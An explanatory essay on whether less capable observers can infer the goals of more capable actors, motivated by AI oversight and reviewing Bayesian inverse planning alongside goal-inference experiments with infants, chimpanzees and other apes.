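# Can weaker minds infer the goals of much stronger minds from behaviour?

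## How one mind infers another's goals, and what a capability gap changes

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A person who sees a neighbour stop at the front door and pat one pocket after another concludes, without being told, that the neighbour wants a key. Psychologists have looked for this ability in infants, apes and dogs, and computer scientists have written programs that do a version of it.

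Most everyday cases of inferring goals involve people of roughly equal ability. It is less clear what happens when the observer is much less capable than the actor. This matters in practice for overseeing AI systems, which already outperform their overseers at many tasks. An overseer who is better at the job than the system can check each step, but one who could not do the job will see steps whose purpose they don't understand, and must still judge whether those steps serve the task or something else. Asking the system is only a partial solution, because its answer is also behaviour that the overseer has to interpret.

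Call the mind doing the inferring the observer, and the mind whose goal it tries to infer the actor. A capability gap is a difference between the two in planning, knowledge or concepts. (An actor can be far ahead in one of these and level, or even behind, in another.)

### Goals, plans and beliefs

A goal is the outcome an actor pursues, a plan is the means it chooses, and a belief is something it takes to be true. Suppose a woman walks to the station to catch a train to work, not knowing that the railway has cancelled it. Her goal is to get to work, her plan is to take the train, and she falsely believes that it is running. An observer who knows about the cancellation but forgets that she doesn't will find the walk pointless or invent some other reason for it. Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour reveals what an animal wants only to someone who knows what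 it thinks, and reveals what it thinks only to someone who knows what it wants.

A goal can also be a step towards a further goal. When someone walks to catch a train to work, catching the train is the goal of the walk and part of the plan for getting to work. An observer can therefore be right about the immediate goal without knowing the further one.

A failed plan can still show clearly what the actor wanted. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that infers goals while allowing for actors who plan only a little way ahead. In one example, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key to get closer and strands itself, because it needed to collect two other keys. The algorithm still infers that the agent wants the blue gem. In this case the actor makes the mistake, and the observer knows enough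 to recognise it. When a weaker mind oversees a stronger one, the observer is more likely to be the one making mistakes, and it may not know enough to recognise them.

None of this requires deciding whether the actor has a mind. The developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, point out that an observer can attribute a goal by reasoning about the present state of the world and a possible future one, without referring to anyone's mental states. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a study of macaques, uses a stricter notion, in which goals inside the actor drive a goal-directed action more than outside stimuli do. The looser notion is enough to ask what outcome an AI system's behaviour is steering towards. Watching the system may not settle whether it represents that outcome internally.

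### Inverse planning

An observer can infer a goal from an action in several ways, and a capability gap weakens some of them more than others. The observer can learn from experience which movements tend to precede which outcomes, but Csibra and Gergely note that this doesn't help when the actor uses a means the observer has never seen. It can also simulate the action using its own system for planning movements, and infer what goal it would have if it did the same. This works only for actions the observer is capable of, and the actions that reveal most about a stronger actor's goals may well be ones the observer can't perform.

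The observer then asks which goal would make the action sensible. This relies on the efficiency assumption, which is that the actor takes a low-effort route to its goal, given its situation. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call this the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal within the constraints of reality. The observer need not be able to perform the action, but it does need some idea of how much effort the action takes and how much the alternatives would have taken.

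Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this into mathematics. Planning runs from a goal to actions; inverse planning runs from actions back to the goal, by way of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. P(goal), the prior, is how probable the observer thought that goal was before seeing the actions, and P(actions | goal) is how probable the actions would be if the actor had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal on its list, then scales the results to add up to one.

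The efficiency assumption enters through the middle term. For a single action,

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

where the extra cost is what the actor would waste by taking this action and then doing as well as it can, compared with taking the cheapest route throughout. The number β sets how reliably the actor avoids waste. At β = 0 it picks its actions at random, and as β grows it takes the cheapest route almost without exception.

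People's judgements follow this model closely, at least in simple mazes. Baker and colleagues showed sixteen participants a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the dot's way was solid in some versions and had a gap in others. When the dot went round a solid wall, participants rated A and B about equally likely, because the route to either goal went round the wall. When it went round a wall with a gap, they rated B less likely, because an actor heading for B would have gone through the gap. The best version of the model, which let the actor occasionally change its goal, correlated with the ratings at 0.97.

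So the inference depends on the routes an actor passes up as well as the one it takes, and an observer can use the passed-up routes as evidence only if it knows they exist. In the maze, everyone knew the routes, because the model assumes the actor's beliefs match the environment and the participants could see the environment on the screen. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends inverse planning to actors who slip or plan badly, but still gives actor and observer a shared model of the world. That assumption is reasonable for a maze, but a capability gap can make it false.

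### A shortcut the observer does not know

An actor stands in a long corridor with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right. Each step costs 1, so a step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the total cost, 1 for the step and 1 for the step back. We set β = 1 and assume the observer initially considers both goals equally likely.

The actor takes one step left. If its goal is A, this step wastes nothing and has weight exp(0) = 1, while a step right would have weight exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. Scaling the two weights to add up to one gives the left step a probability of 0.88. If the goal is B, the weights swap and the left step has a probability of 0.12. With equal priors, the observer therefore gives A a probability of 0.88 after a single step, which seems about right for so little evidence.

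In a variation of this example, a tunnel leads directly to A. Its entrance is some way to the right, so the shortest route to A begins with several steps towards B. The actor knows about the tunnel, but the observer does not. The actor, who wants A, takes three steps right.

Each step multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(2), or about 7.4, so after three steps the odds are roughly 403 to 1 and the observer gives B a probability of 0.998. An observer with the full map would have learned nothing from the same three steps and would still be at 0.5, because the steps are equally sensible for either goal (assuming that a step left would now waste 2 in both cases). The weaker observer should also be unsure, but it is wrongly almost certain of B.

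Watching for longer does not help while the two routes overlap; a fourth step raises the odds for the wrong goal to nearly 3,000 to 1. An observer who knows that the actor is highly competent might reasonably raise β to 2, but this makes the error worse, because three steps then yield odds of about 163,000 to 1 for the wrong goal. Lowering β to 0.5 brings the probability of B down to 0.95, which is still badly wrong, and it loses information from every step the observer did understand.

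A better remedy is for the observer to allow for routes it doesn't know about. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent chance to there being an unknown route to A that starts off to the right. After three steps right, the probability of B is then about 0.91, and further steps right can hardly raise it, because the unknown route would explain them equally well. But the result now depends mostly on the 10 per cent figure, and the actor's steps don't help the observer choose that figure.

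When the actor arrives at A, the observer can correct its judgement about the final destination. Whether it also corrects its judgement about the earlier steps depends on whether it sees the tunnel. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, the dot went through the gap, as if heading for B, and then turned towards A. Participants revised their ratings, and the model's best explanation was that the actor had changed its goal. An observer who misses the tunnel can reach the same explanation, and will then make the same mistake the next time the actor sets off to the right.

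### Planning, knowledge and concepts

The tunnel example involves a gap in knowledge, because the actor knows a fact that the observer doesn't. A gap in planning can cause the same error even when the observer has all the facts. For instance, the tunnel may be on the observer's map, but the observer fails to work out that it leads to A. There may also be a gap in concepts, where the actor pursues an outcome or uses a means that the observer cannot conceive of.

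These gaps enter the formula in different places. Missing knowledge and weak planning both distort the observer's estimate of extra cost, while a missing concept can remove the true goal from the list of candidates. The common picture of intelligence as a single scale, with people at some point on it and superintelligence further up, hides this difference. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises that picture.

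*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) gives an example of the planning gap. A robot wants to open either an orange door or a green one, and must first collect three parts to make a key of the right colour. The path it takes could be a way to collect the orange parts, and people tend to infer that it wants the orange door. But the robot passed up a shorter way to collect those parts, so a full inverse planner infers that it wants the green door. People can see everything on the screen, but they do not search through enough of the possible routes.

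Nakahashi and Yamada then tested 47 adults on a similar task, in which an agent gathers parts to build one of four products. Full inverse planning correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.765, while a model in which observers favour plans that are easy to predict correlated at 0.916. The full model also fitted people worse when the agent had more kinds of part still to collect, which is when the number of possible plans grows. Because the experimenters picked paths on which the two models would disagree, the figures are better evidence of the kind of error people make than of how often they make it. A few participants did match the full model. The agent didn't need to be highly intelligent to cause this difficulty; it only needed more possible routes than a person would bother to compare. Comparing them for every candidate goal is demanding for any observer.

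A knowledge gap can hinder inference less than the tunnel example suggests, provided the observer knows roughly what it is missing. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to infer what an actor believes and perceives as well as what it wants. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied that kind of inference to a treasure hunt. Players needed an amulet to pass a barrier and did not know which of several wizards held it. For a small penalty, they could watch another player. They did not know that player's goal, but they knew the player had full information about the amulets. On one map, people watched for an average of 2.86 steps before acting, since by the third step the other player's turn had shown which wizard had the amulet.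 When the experimenters added two more wizards, the average rose to 7.0 steps.

These observers inferred the missing fact from the better-informed actor's behaviour. Unlike the observer in the corridor, whose hypotheses did not include a tunnel, they knew a fact was missing and could list the possible answers.

A gap in concepts can leave the actor's goal off the observer's list. A goal the observer cannot formulate has a prior of zero, so no amount of behaviour can raise its probability. Because the scaling step makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, the observer may end up sure of whichever goal fits least badly. One possible warning sign is that even the best goal on the list makes the actor's behaviour look wasteful, which suggests that a goal may be missing. The observer in the corridor would get no such warning, because B fitted the steps as well as any goal could.

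Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoToM* that conventional inverse planning relies on hypotheses written by hand. Their system has a large language model propose the hypotheses instead, which makes the list more flexible but still limits it to what the model can come up with. How much this limit matters depends on the size of the capability gap being considered. Conitzer suggests that people working on AI alignment may implicitly be picturing a gap much smaller than the one between humans and ants.

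### Why infants and animals count as evidence

Infants, apes and dogs spend their lives among actors who plan further ahead than they do, know more, and have concepts they lack. Researchers can check an observer's guess about what such an actor wants, because they can tell the person in the experiment what to do. Guesses about an AI system are harder to check, because its goal is often what is in dispute. Inferring goals also doesn't seem to require an adult mind. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) found that infants who had watched an agent reach two goals equally often expected it to prefer the one it had worked harder to reach.

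A subject could pass such a test by behaviour-reading, which means predicting what an actor will do from learned regularities in its behaviour, without representing its goals or other mental states. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* cites, for example, the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it, which could make a subject appear to understand false belief. According to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tests without language usually cannot distinguish a subject that follows such rules from one that attributes intentions, and the dispute over how to distinguish them has run longest in research on apes.

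The mazes show how easily the problem arises even with adults. Baker and colleagues also tested a crude rule that the actor's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards. In their first experiment, the rule's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.96, against 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model, and on most trials the two gave much the same answer. They differed on a small group of trials where the dot's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well and only its earlier detour round the gap favoured A. On those trials, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule made them equally likely. An experiment without those trials could hardly have distinguished the rule from the model.

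## Infants watching adults

Infants cannot say what they think an adult is trying to do, so psychologists infer it from where infants look and for how long. Many experiments use habituation, in which an experimenter repeats an event until the infant's looking time drops to a preset level, then shows two altered versions of it. If infants look longer at one version, researchers usually conclude that the infants did not expect it.

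### The goal-switch test

In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, Woodward (1998) used habituation to test whether infants connect a reach with the object or with the movement. Two toys, say a ball and a bear, sit side by side. An actor reaches for the ball and grasps it on every trial until the infant loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys. In one test event, the actor reaches to the other side and takes the ball again. In the other, she reaches to the same side as before and takes the bear. Infants should look longer at the first event if they have learned only where the arm goes, and longer at the second if they expect the actor to pursue the ball.

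Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor took the new toy. Five-month-olds did too, though less strongly, and another study found the effect at six months. Nine-month-olds did not show the effect when Woodward replaced the arm with an inanimate object of about the same size. Six-month-olds did not show it even when the object had digits that closed on the toy. The infants were therefore not responding only to the repeated contact between two objects.

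Woo, Tan and colleagues write in *Socially evaluative contexts facilitate mentalizing* that later studies have consistently replicated this looking-time result, some with infants as young as three months. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) find in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* that the evidence from infants younger than about five months is more mixed.

What the infants understood is less certain. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that they may have linked the hand with the toy without seeing the reach as an attempt to get it. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) add that an actor who always takes the ball may want the ball or may just not want the bear.

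Woo and colleagues describe an experiment that makes it less likely that infants merely associate the hand with the toy. Six-month-olds watched an agent reach for one of two objects. The infants could see both, but the agent could see only the one it reached for. When the objects later changed places, the infants did not expect the agent to reach for the same one again. As with the routes in the maze, passing up an option reveals a preference only if the actor knew about it. According to Robson and Kuhlmeier, infants also don't assume that one person has the same goal as another, which suggests that they treat the goal as belonging to the actor and not to the toy.

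### Efficient movement

In experiments published in 1995 and 1999, Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues tested whether infants see an action as a means to an end. As Csibra describes them, infants watched an animation in which a ball approached another ball by jumping over an obstacle between them. Once the infants had grown used to this, the experimenters removed the obstacle. In one test event the ball jumped anyway, and in the other it went straight across. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump.

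The infants had already seen the jump many times, while the straight path was new. If they had learned only how the ball moves, they should have looked longer at the straight path. The result makes sense if they saw the jump as a way to reach the other ball, and found it odd once there was nothing to jump over. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the start, so the jump never served a purpose. Infants who watched that version did not treat the later jump as odd.

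*Teleological Stance*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, suggests that the effect is real but modest. It pools 36 experimental conditions and finds an average effect of d = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation. In 17 control conditions, the average was close to zero. The review found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. It also found that infants are likely to stop expecting efficiency from an agent that has already acted inefficiently.

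Infants apply the same standard to people. Csibra describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead while she held a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. Only a minority copied her, whereas most infants in an earlier study had copied an adult whose hands were free. The infants seem to have worked out that the woman used her head because her hands were busy, and that this reason did not apply to them.

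An infant who expects efficiency can also infer a goal that the actor never reaches. In another of Csibra's animations, a large ball chases a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap, the large one has to go round, and both leave the screen before the chase ends. Twelve-month-olds then saw one of two follow-ups. Some saw the gap widen, and they looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it went through. Others saw the rest of the chase, in which the small ball stopped, and they looked longer when the large ball went past it than when the large ball stopped beside it. Wagner's *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* controlled for the amount of motion and again found that infants looked longer at the ending without a catch. Infants who had first watched movement that was not a chase showed no looking preference.

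### What makes a moving shape look goal-directed

Woodward's infants did not attribute a goal to an inanimate object that grasped a toy, yet infants readily attributed one to a ball on a screen. How a thing moves seems to matter more than whether it looks like a person. *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object* (Lonardo, Völter and colleagues, 2024) lists three features from the infant literature that lead infants to attribute goals. The first is that the agent varies its route but ends at the same target. An agent that always takes the same path could be following the path, whereas one that arrives by several paths is more likely to be after the target. The second is efficient movement, for the reasons the jumping ball illustrates. The third is a visible effect when the agent arrives, such as a toy that squeaks or moves.

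Movement that starts without an outside push also helps infants attribute goals, but Csibra found that they could do so without direct evidence of what had set the object moving. Whether a visible effect helps depends on the infant's age. In *The impact of salient action effects*, six-month-olds failed to look ahead to where a human hand was going even when its arrival produced a striking effect. Seven-month-olds looked ahead when there was an effect, and eleven-month-olds did so even without one.

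These cues matter most if infants can use them to interpret actions they could not perform themselves. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* contrasts two kinds of theory. In experience-based accounts, infants understand an action from their own experience of doing it. In cue-based accounts, cues like these can be enough.

There is good evidence that performing an action helps infants recognise its goal when others do it. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a study of three-month-olds, who can extend their arms but can't yet grasp reliably. Experimenters gave some of them Velcro mittens that picked up Velcro toys. After playing with the mittens and toys, the infants passed a version of the goal-switch test in which the actor wore the same mittens, while infants without the practice had no clear expectation. Watching someone else use the mittens did not help. Similarly,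 ten-month-olds who had used a cane to pull in a toy were later sensitive to the goal of an adult doing the same, unlike those who had only watched the training.

But infants also attribute goals to animated shapes, to unfamiliar uses of tools and to movements that no human body could make, so attributing a goal can't always require experience of the exact action. The lecture series *Origins of Mind* proposes, as a compromise, that infants under about nine months track goals through their own motor system, which limits them to actions close to ones they could do. It attributes apparent exceptions, such as the chasing ball, to a cruder perceptual sense that something is alive.

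### Failed attempts and refusals

A failed action is a harder test because the observer has to infer an outcome it did not see. Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and apparently failing to do something with an unfamiliar object. When the infants got the object, they performed the action the adult seemed to have intended instead of copying the failure.

Bellagamba and Tomasello found in 1999 that twelve-month-olds fail this task. Csibra suggests that the task may require more than goal inference, since the infant has to set aside the result it saw and replace it with one it only inferred. This would explain why infants of this age fail here but can infer the missing end of a chase.

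The evidence for younger infants is mixed. Woo and colleagues count two papers in which seven- to eight-month-olds understood a failed reach for a distant object and two in which they did not. They argue that infants do better when the action shows whether someone would make a good social partner. In the studies they cite, a character struggled to climb a hill while others pushed it up or down. Three-month-olds preferred to look at the helper, which suggests they understood what the climber was trying to do.

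A much larger study has since weakened that argument. ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment, repeated the hill test as a choice between two characters. *Infants’ social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports results from 37 laboratories on five continents, which tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Only 49.34 per cent chose the helper, as expected from guessing. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.85 per cent of infants chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. These results make a preference for helpers poor evidence that infants understand the climber's goal, though infants could understand it and still not care who helped.

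In the unwilling–unable test, an adult either refuses to hand over a toy or tries and fails. The infant goes without the toy in both cases, so the outcome can't explain a difference in reaction. Woo and colleagues report that infants from six months show more impatience with an unwilling adult than with an unable one. *Origins of Mind* lists the best-known version, by Behne and colleagues (2005), as evidence of goal tracking at nine months. Impatience is an indirect measure, though, because an infant might dislike the way a refusal looks without inferring anything about what the adult wanted.

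Gweon and Schulz asked whether infants can tell if a failure is due to the person or to the object. *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?* (Bastos, Foster and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave dogs a similar problem, describes the procedure. In each version, adults pressed a button on a green toy four times in total, trying to make a sound. In one version, a single adult succeeded twice and failed twice. In another, two adults each succeeded once and failed once. In the last, one adult succeeded both times and the other failed both times. The infants then tried the toy themselves and got no sound.

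The toy had worked on half the attempts in every version, so its overall success rate could not explain differences in how infants reacted. When success had not depended on who pressed the button, infants tended to reach for a new toy, as if theirs were faulty. When one adult had always succeeded and the other had always failed, infants more often handed the toy to a parent. This suggests that infants can distinguish what someone is trying to do from whether that person can do it. They also seem to allow that a more capable person might succeed where they have failed.

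### Findings that did not replicate

Looking times show how infants react to a completed action. Anticipatory looks, which Applin and Kibbe (2019) distinguish from looking times, show what an infant predicts before the action happens. Cannon and Woodward (2012) adapted the goal-switch test to measure anticipation. Eleven-month-olds watched a hand grasp the same one of two objects three times, and then saw the objects in swapped positions. The hand started moving again but stopped before turning towards either object. The infants looked ahead to the object it had grasped before, in its new place.

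Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants’ perception of goal-directed actions*, could not reproduce this. They ran five experiments with 12-month-olds, starting with a cartoon fish and changing the set-up step by step until it matched the original as closely as possible. The closest version used a newly filmed hand reaching for a red ball or a green frog, and infants made 66 anticipatory looks to the old location and 44 to the goal. When the researchers scored the data by the original method, the infants performed at chance.

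A second laboratory added a sixth infant experiment, with 11-month-olds. Across all six, 178 infants made 681 anticipatory looks, of which 423 went to the old location and 258 to the goal. The infants mostly predicted that the actor would repeat its movement, a form of behaviour-reading that gives the wrong answer in a goal-switch test.

The second laboratory also tested 35 adults. When they watched the hand, they too tended to look at the old location, but when they watched a cartoon pig walk towards one of two targets, they looked first at the goal. Adults know that people reach for things they want, and Ganglmayer and colleagues concede that the hand test may not measure the same ability in adults as in children. It may not measure goal understanding very well in anyone, since a person can know what an actor wants and still glance at where the action happened last time. The failed replication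 is therefore stronger evidence against infants using goals to guide their gaze than against infants inferring goals at all.

Looking measures also leave researchers much freedom in how they analyse the data. In *The pupil collaboration* (Calignano, Russo and Valenza, 2023), seven teams analysed the same recordings of 30 nine-month-olds watching a version of Woodward's test, using pupil size to measure the infants' response. Two teams found no significant effect, and the other five disagreed about the pattern.

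The evidence that infants understand false beliefs is weaker. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the first prominent experiment, by Onishi and Baillargeon. An actor left a toy in one place, and it moved to another while she was away. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer when she returned and searched where the toy really was than when she searched where she had left it. *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) then reported that 25-month-olds look ahead to where a mistaken actor will search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* notes that the 2007 study had only 20 participants, ten in each of two conditions.

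Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to find the effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds, and failed again in a preregistered replication with 78 children aged 25 months. In *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first to the place that matched the actor's false belief, no better than chance.

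ManyBabies 2, a separate project in the same collaboration, first tested whether toddlers' anticipatory looks depend on what an actor knows. Participants watched an animated chase in which the chaser either knew or did not know where its target had gone. Zimmer, whose doctoral dissertation includes the study, reports that toddlers and adults both made reliable predictions from the chaser's goal. Adults' looks also varied with what the chaser knew, but toddlers' looks did not consistently vary in this way. Timing differences and distracting details in the animation might explain the toddlers' results, and Zimmer recommends fixing them before the planned false-belief study with children.

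These results fit Csibra and Gergely's view that infants at first attribute goals without attributing beliefs. Such an infant can make the same mistake as the observer in the corridor whenever an adult knows something the infant does not.

### How far ahead infants can see

The goals in these experiments are immediate: a toy on a stage, a place beside another ball, or a sound from a button. Infants have more trouble when the action is only a step towards the goal. In an experiment that Csibra describes, Woodward and Sommerville (2000) showed 12-month-olds a hand that touched a transparent box, opened it and took out the toy inside. After the toys in two boxes changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which suggests that they had understood the first touch as a step towards the toy. When the toys had been in front of the boxes, so that touching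 a box didn't help to get them, infants did not expect the hand to follow the toy.

*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) notes that infants aged five to ten months can infer the goal of a direct reach but are less able to infer that someone opening a box wants what is inside. Young infants have the same difficulty with their own actions. When a toy lies out of reach on a blanket, they do not pull the blanket towards them, even when they are physically able to. Their ability to understand other people's plans seems to develop along with their ability to make their own.

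Infants can also recognise information as a goal. Varga found that infants expect an agent to explore new objects in preference to familiar ones. They also looked longer when an agent chose the less informative of two actions that took equal effort. Information is more abstract than a toy, although here the agent could get it immediately from something in front of the infant.

No study appears to show infants inferring a goal that an adult will reach only much later, or one that depends on concepts the infant lacks. Looking-time tests give researchers little opportunity to check, because they rely on short events that an infant can watch repeatedly. The adults in these experiments knew far more than the infants and could plan much further ahead, but they did not use these abilities in the actions the infants watched. An infant watching a parent fill in a tax form might work out that the parent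 wants the pen, but would have no way to infer that the parent is trying to file taxes.

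## Apes watching people

Research on whether apes can infer what people want began with a chimpanzee called Sarah. Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They showed Sarah four short videos of a man in a cage like hers, trying to get bananas. In one video the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another they lay outside the bars. In the other two a box blocked his reach, and in one of these cement blocks weighed the box down. Sarah's trainer paused each video near the end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not give the answer away.

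Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem where the man needed to take the cement blocks off the box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff suggest that a chimpanzee is so strong that Sarah probably didn't see why anyone would bother removing them. If so, she may have understood what the man wanted but misjudged the effort involved, because she went by her own strength instead of his.

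She could have earned her score without thinking about his goal, since she had faced similar problems herself and may have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. To test this, Premack and Woodruff added problems she had never solved, such as a man locked in a cage and a man shivering beside a heater that had gone out. She made no errors when the alternatives were easy to tell apart, and one error in twelve choices when she had to distinguish, say, an intact key from a twisted or broken one. But she had often watched her trainers do such jobs. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, calls the evidence equivocal because it came from a single language-trained ape who may just have associated keys with doors.

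Another test made Sarah's answers harder to interpret. When the man in the video was Keith, her favourite trainer, she chose the photograph of a good outcome in all eight trials. When he was Bill, whom she didn't much like, she chose it twice in eight trials. In the other six she picked failures and mishaps, such as Bill lying on the floor under the cement blocks. So when she picked a picture of Keith standing on a box, she may have been predicting what he would do, or choosing what she would like to see happen to him.

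### People who will not and people who cannot

In 2004, Call, Hare and colleagues studied chimpanzees in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*. An experimenter repeatedly gave a chimpanzee food through a transparent panel, but on some trials he did not. On some of those trials he acted unwilling by staring at the food on the table, eating it himself, or teasing the chimpanzee with it.

For each of these, the researchers devised two similar-looking actions in which the experimenter was willing to give the food but unable to. They matched the food's movement and the direction of his gaze as closely as they could. Tomasello describes two counterparts to the teasing. In one, the experimenter clumsily dropped the food on its way to the chimpanzee and it rolled back to him. In the other, he tried to force the food through a hole that was too small, then took it back.

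The chimpanzees left earlier when the experimenter was unwilling rather than unable to give them food, and they begged and made noise more while they stayed. They reacted in much the same way to all three kinds of unwillingness, though these looked very different, and were more patient with all six kinds of inability. A chimpanzee that went only by how the food moved should have reacted to teasing as it did to the fumble that looked like it. But the chimpanzees could have learned, over years around keepers, that people who fumble with food usually hand it over in the end. They could then have waited for the food without thinking about what the person wanted.

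The results of the macaque version, *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, also fit a simpler explanation. Fifteen Tonkean macaques watched an experimenter move a raisin back and forth near a feeding hole. In the unwilling condition, the hole was open but she kept the raisin out of reach. In the unable condition, a shutter covered the hole and her hand kept striking it. The monkeys spent 35 per cent of their time trying to grab the raisin when she was unwilling and 14 per cent when she was unable. They may have tried more in the unwilling condition simply because the hole was open, without inferring what she wanted.

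The macaques' begging also followed the opposite pattern to the chimpanzees'. They averaged 1.57 begging gestures per trial to the unwilling experimenter and 2.43 to the unable one. They begged most, at 4.36, from an experimenter who was busy with a pebble while the raisin lay on the table. The macaque study concludes that the monkeys could have judged their chances of getting food from the experimenter's movements and the physical obstacle alone.

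Buttelmann and colleagues later tested apes using the same actions in both conditions. In one experiment that Tomasello describes, a person twirled a metal part on the lid of a box that the ape knew held food. The ape had earlier watched the same person handle locks and latches on other boxes. For some apes, the person had then opened those boxes and given them the food inside. For others, the person had left the boxes shut and given them food from a pocket. Apes waited longer if they had seen the boxes opened, as if they took the twirling for an attempt to open this one too. The experiment included chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans.

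In a second experiment, a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards another bucket of food a few metres away. Chimpanzees usually rushed to that bucket. They stayed where they were for longer if a call had just come over a walkie-talkie in the same direction, or if somebody had thrown the person a clipboard that landed short. The movement fitted two goals, and the chimpanzees used what had just happened to choose between them, which is the role of the prior in inverse planning.

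### Hands, claws and occupied feet

Kano and Call used eye-tracking to run a version of the goal-switch test with all four species. The apes first learned that a person's hand usually reached for one object. When the objects changed places, the apes looked ahead to that object in its new position. They made no prediction when a mechanical claw performed the same action.

On this measure apes seem to do better than the infants in Ganglmayer and colleagues' experiments, who mostly looked at the old location. The claw condition also makes it less likely that the apes had just linked the object with whatever moved towards it. But the apes had watched hands take things all their lives and had probably seen very few claws, so familiarity might explain some of the difference between the hand and claw conditions.

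Apes also show some sensitivity to why a person chose a particular method. Buttelmann and colleagues gave six human-raised chimpanzees a version of the test in which an adult turns on a light with her forehead. A person worked a device with an unusual body part, such as a foot, either because his hands were full or for no visible reason. The chimpanzees often copied the odd method when his hands had been free, and mostly used their own hands when his had been full. But when the researchers tested whether apes would give less weight to a person's choice of tool if the other tool had been out of reach, only the orangutans did.

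### An actor who is mistaken

Apes failed the early tests of false belief. In several of them, a competitor or partner saw someone hide an object but was away when it was moved. The apes saw everything, but did not take advantage of knowing that the other would look in the wrong place.

Krupenye and Call's *Theory of mind in animals* describes a 2016 study that changed researchers' view of whether apes understand others' beliefs. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. To hold the apes' attention, the researchers staged a fight between a man and someone in a gorilla costume. The gorilla hid on the right and then moved to a second hiding place on the left. The man left through a door, and while he was gone the gorilla ran away. When the man came back and walked up between the two hiding places, the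 apes tended to look to the left, where he wrongly believed the gorilla was hiding.

Since the gorilla was in neither place, the apes could not succeed by looking at its real location. Paired conditions also ruled out the possibility that the apes were simply looking at the first or last hiding place, or at the last place the man had attended to. A second experiment with a different story gave the same result.

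The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected that low-level effects on attention and memory could have drawn the apes' eyes to the right place, and proposed repeating the test with inanimate shapes that moved in the same way. Krupenye and his colleagues did this and found no evidence for Heyes's explanation. It is harder to rule out that apes have learned that agents look for things where they last saw them. Tomasello, who took part in the 2016 study, also doubts that looking patterns can reveal an understanding of belief, because the ape never has to compare the actor's view with how things really are. The method came from the research on infants and toddlers that has replicated poorly, although the apes' results were consistent across the two experiments.

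Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) therefore tested whether apes would act on another's false belief. A person put an object in one of two boxes, and it was then moved to the other box, either while he watched or while he was away. Both boxes were locked. The person tried to open the original box, now empty, then pushed both towards the ape, who could unlock one. If he had missed the move, apes tended to unlock the box that held the object, as though they knew he wanted it. If he had seen the move, they chose at chance. Krupenye and Call suggest that these apes may have been unsure whether anyone would want to open an empty box. They also note that food was central to every false-belief test that apes had failed and absent from those they had passed, so food may distract apes from reasoning about the person.

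### Why a rival is easier to read than a helper

Apes can use a person's outstretched arm to find food, but whether they do depends on what the person seems to be doing. When a person helpfully points to a container that holds food, chimpanzees often fail to choose it, although dogs readily follow the same hint. Yet Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, cite a study in which chimpanzees took the food that a competitor was trying to reach.

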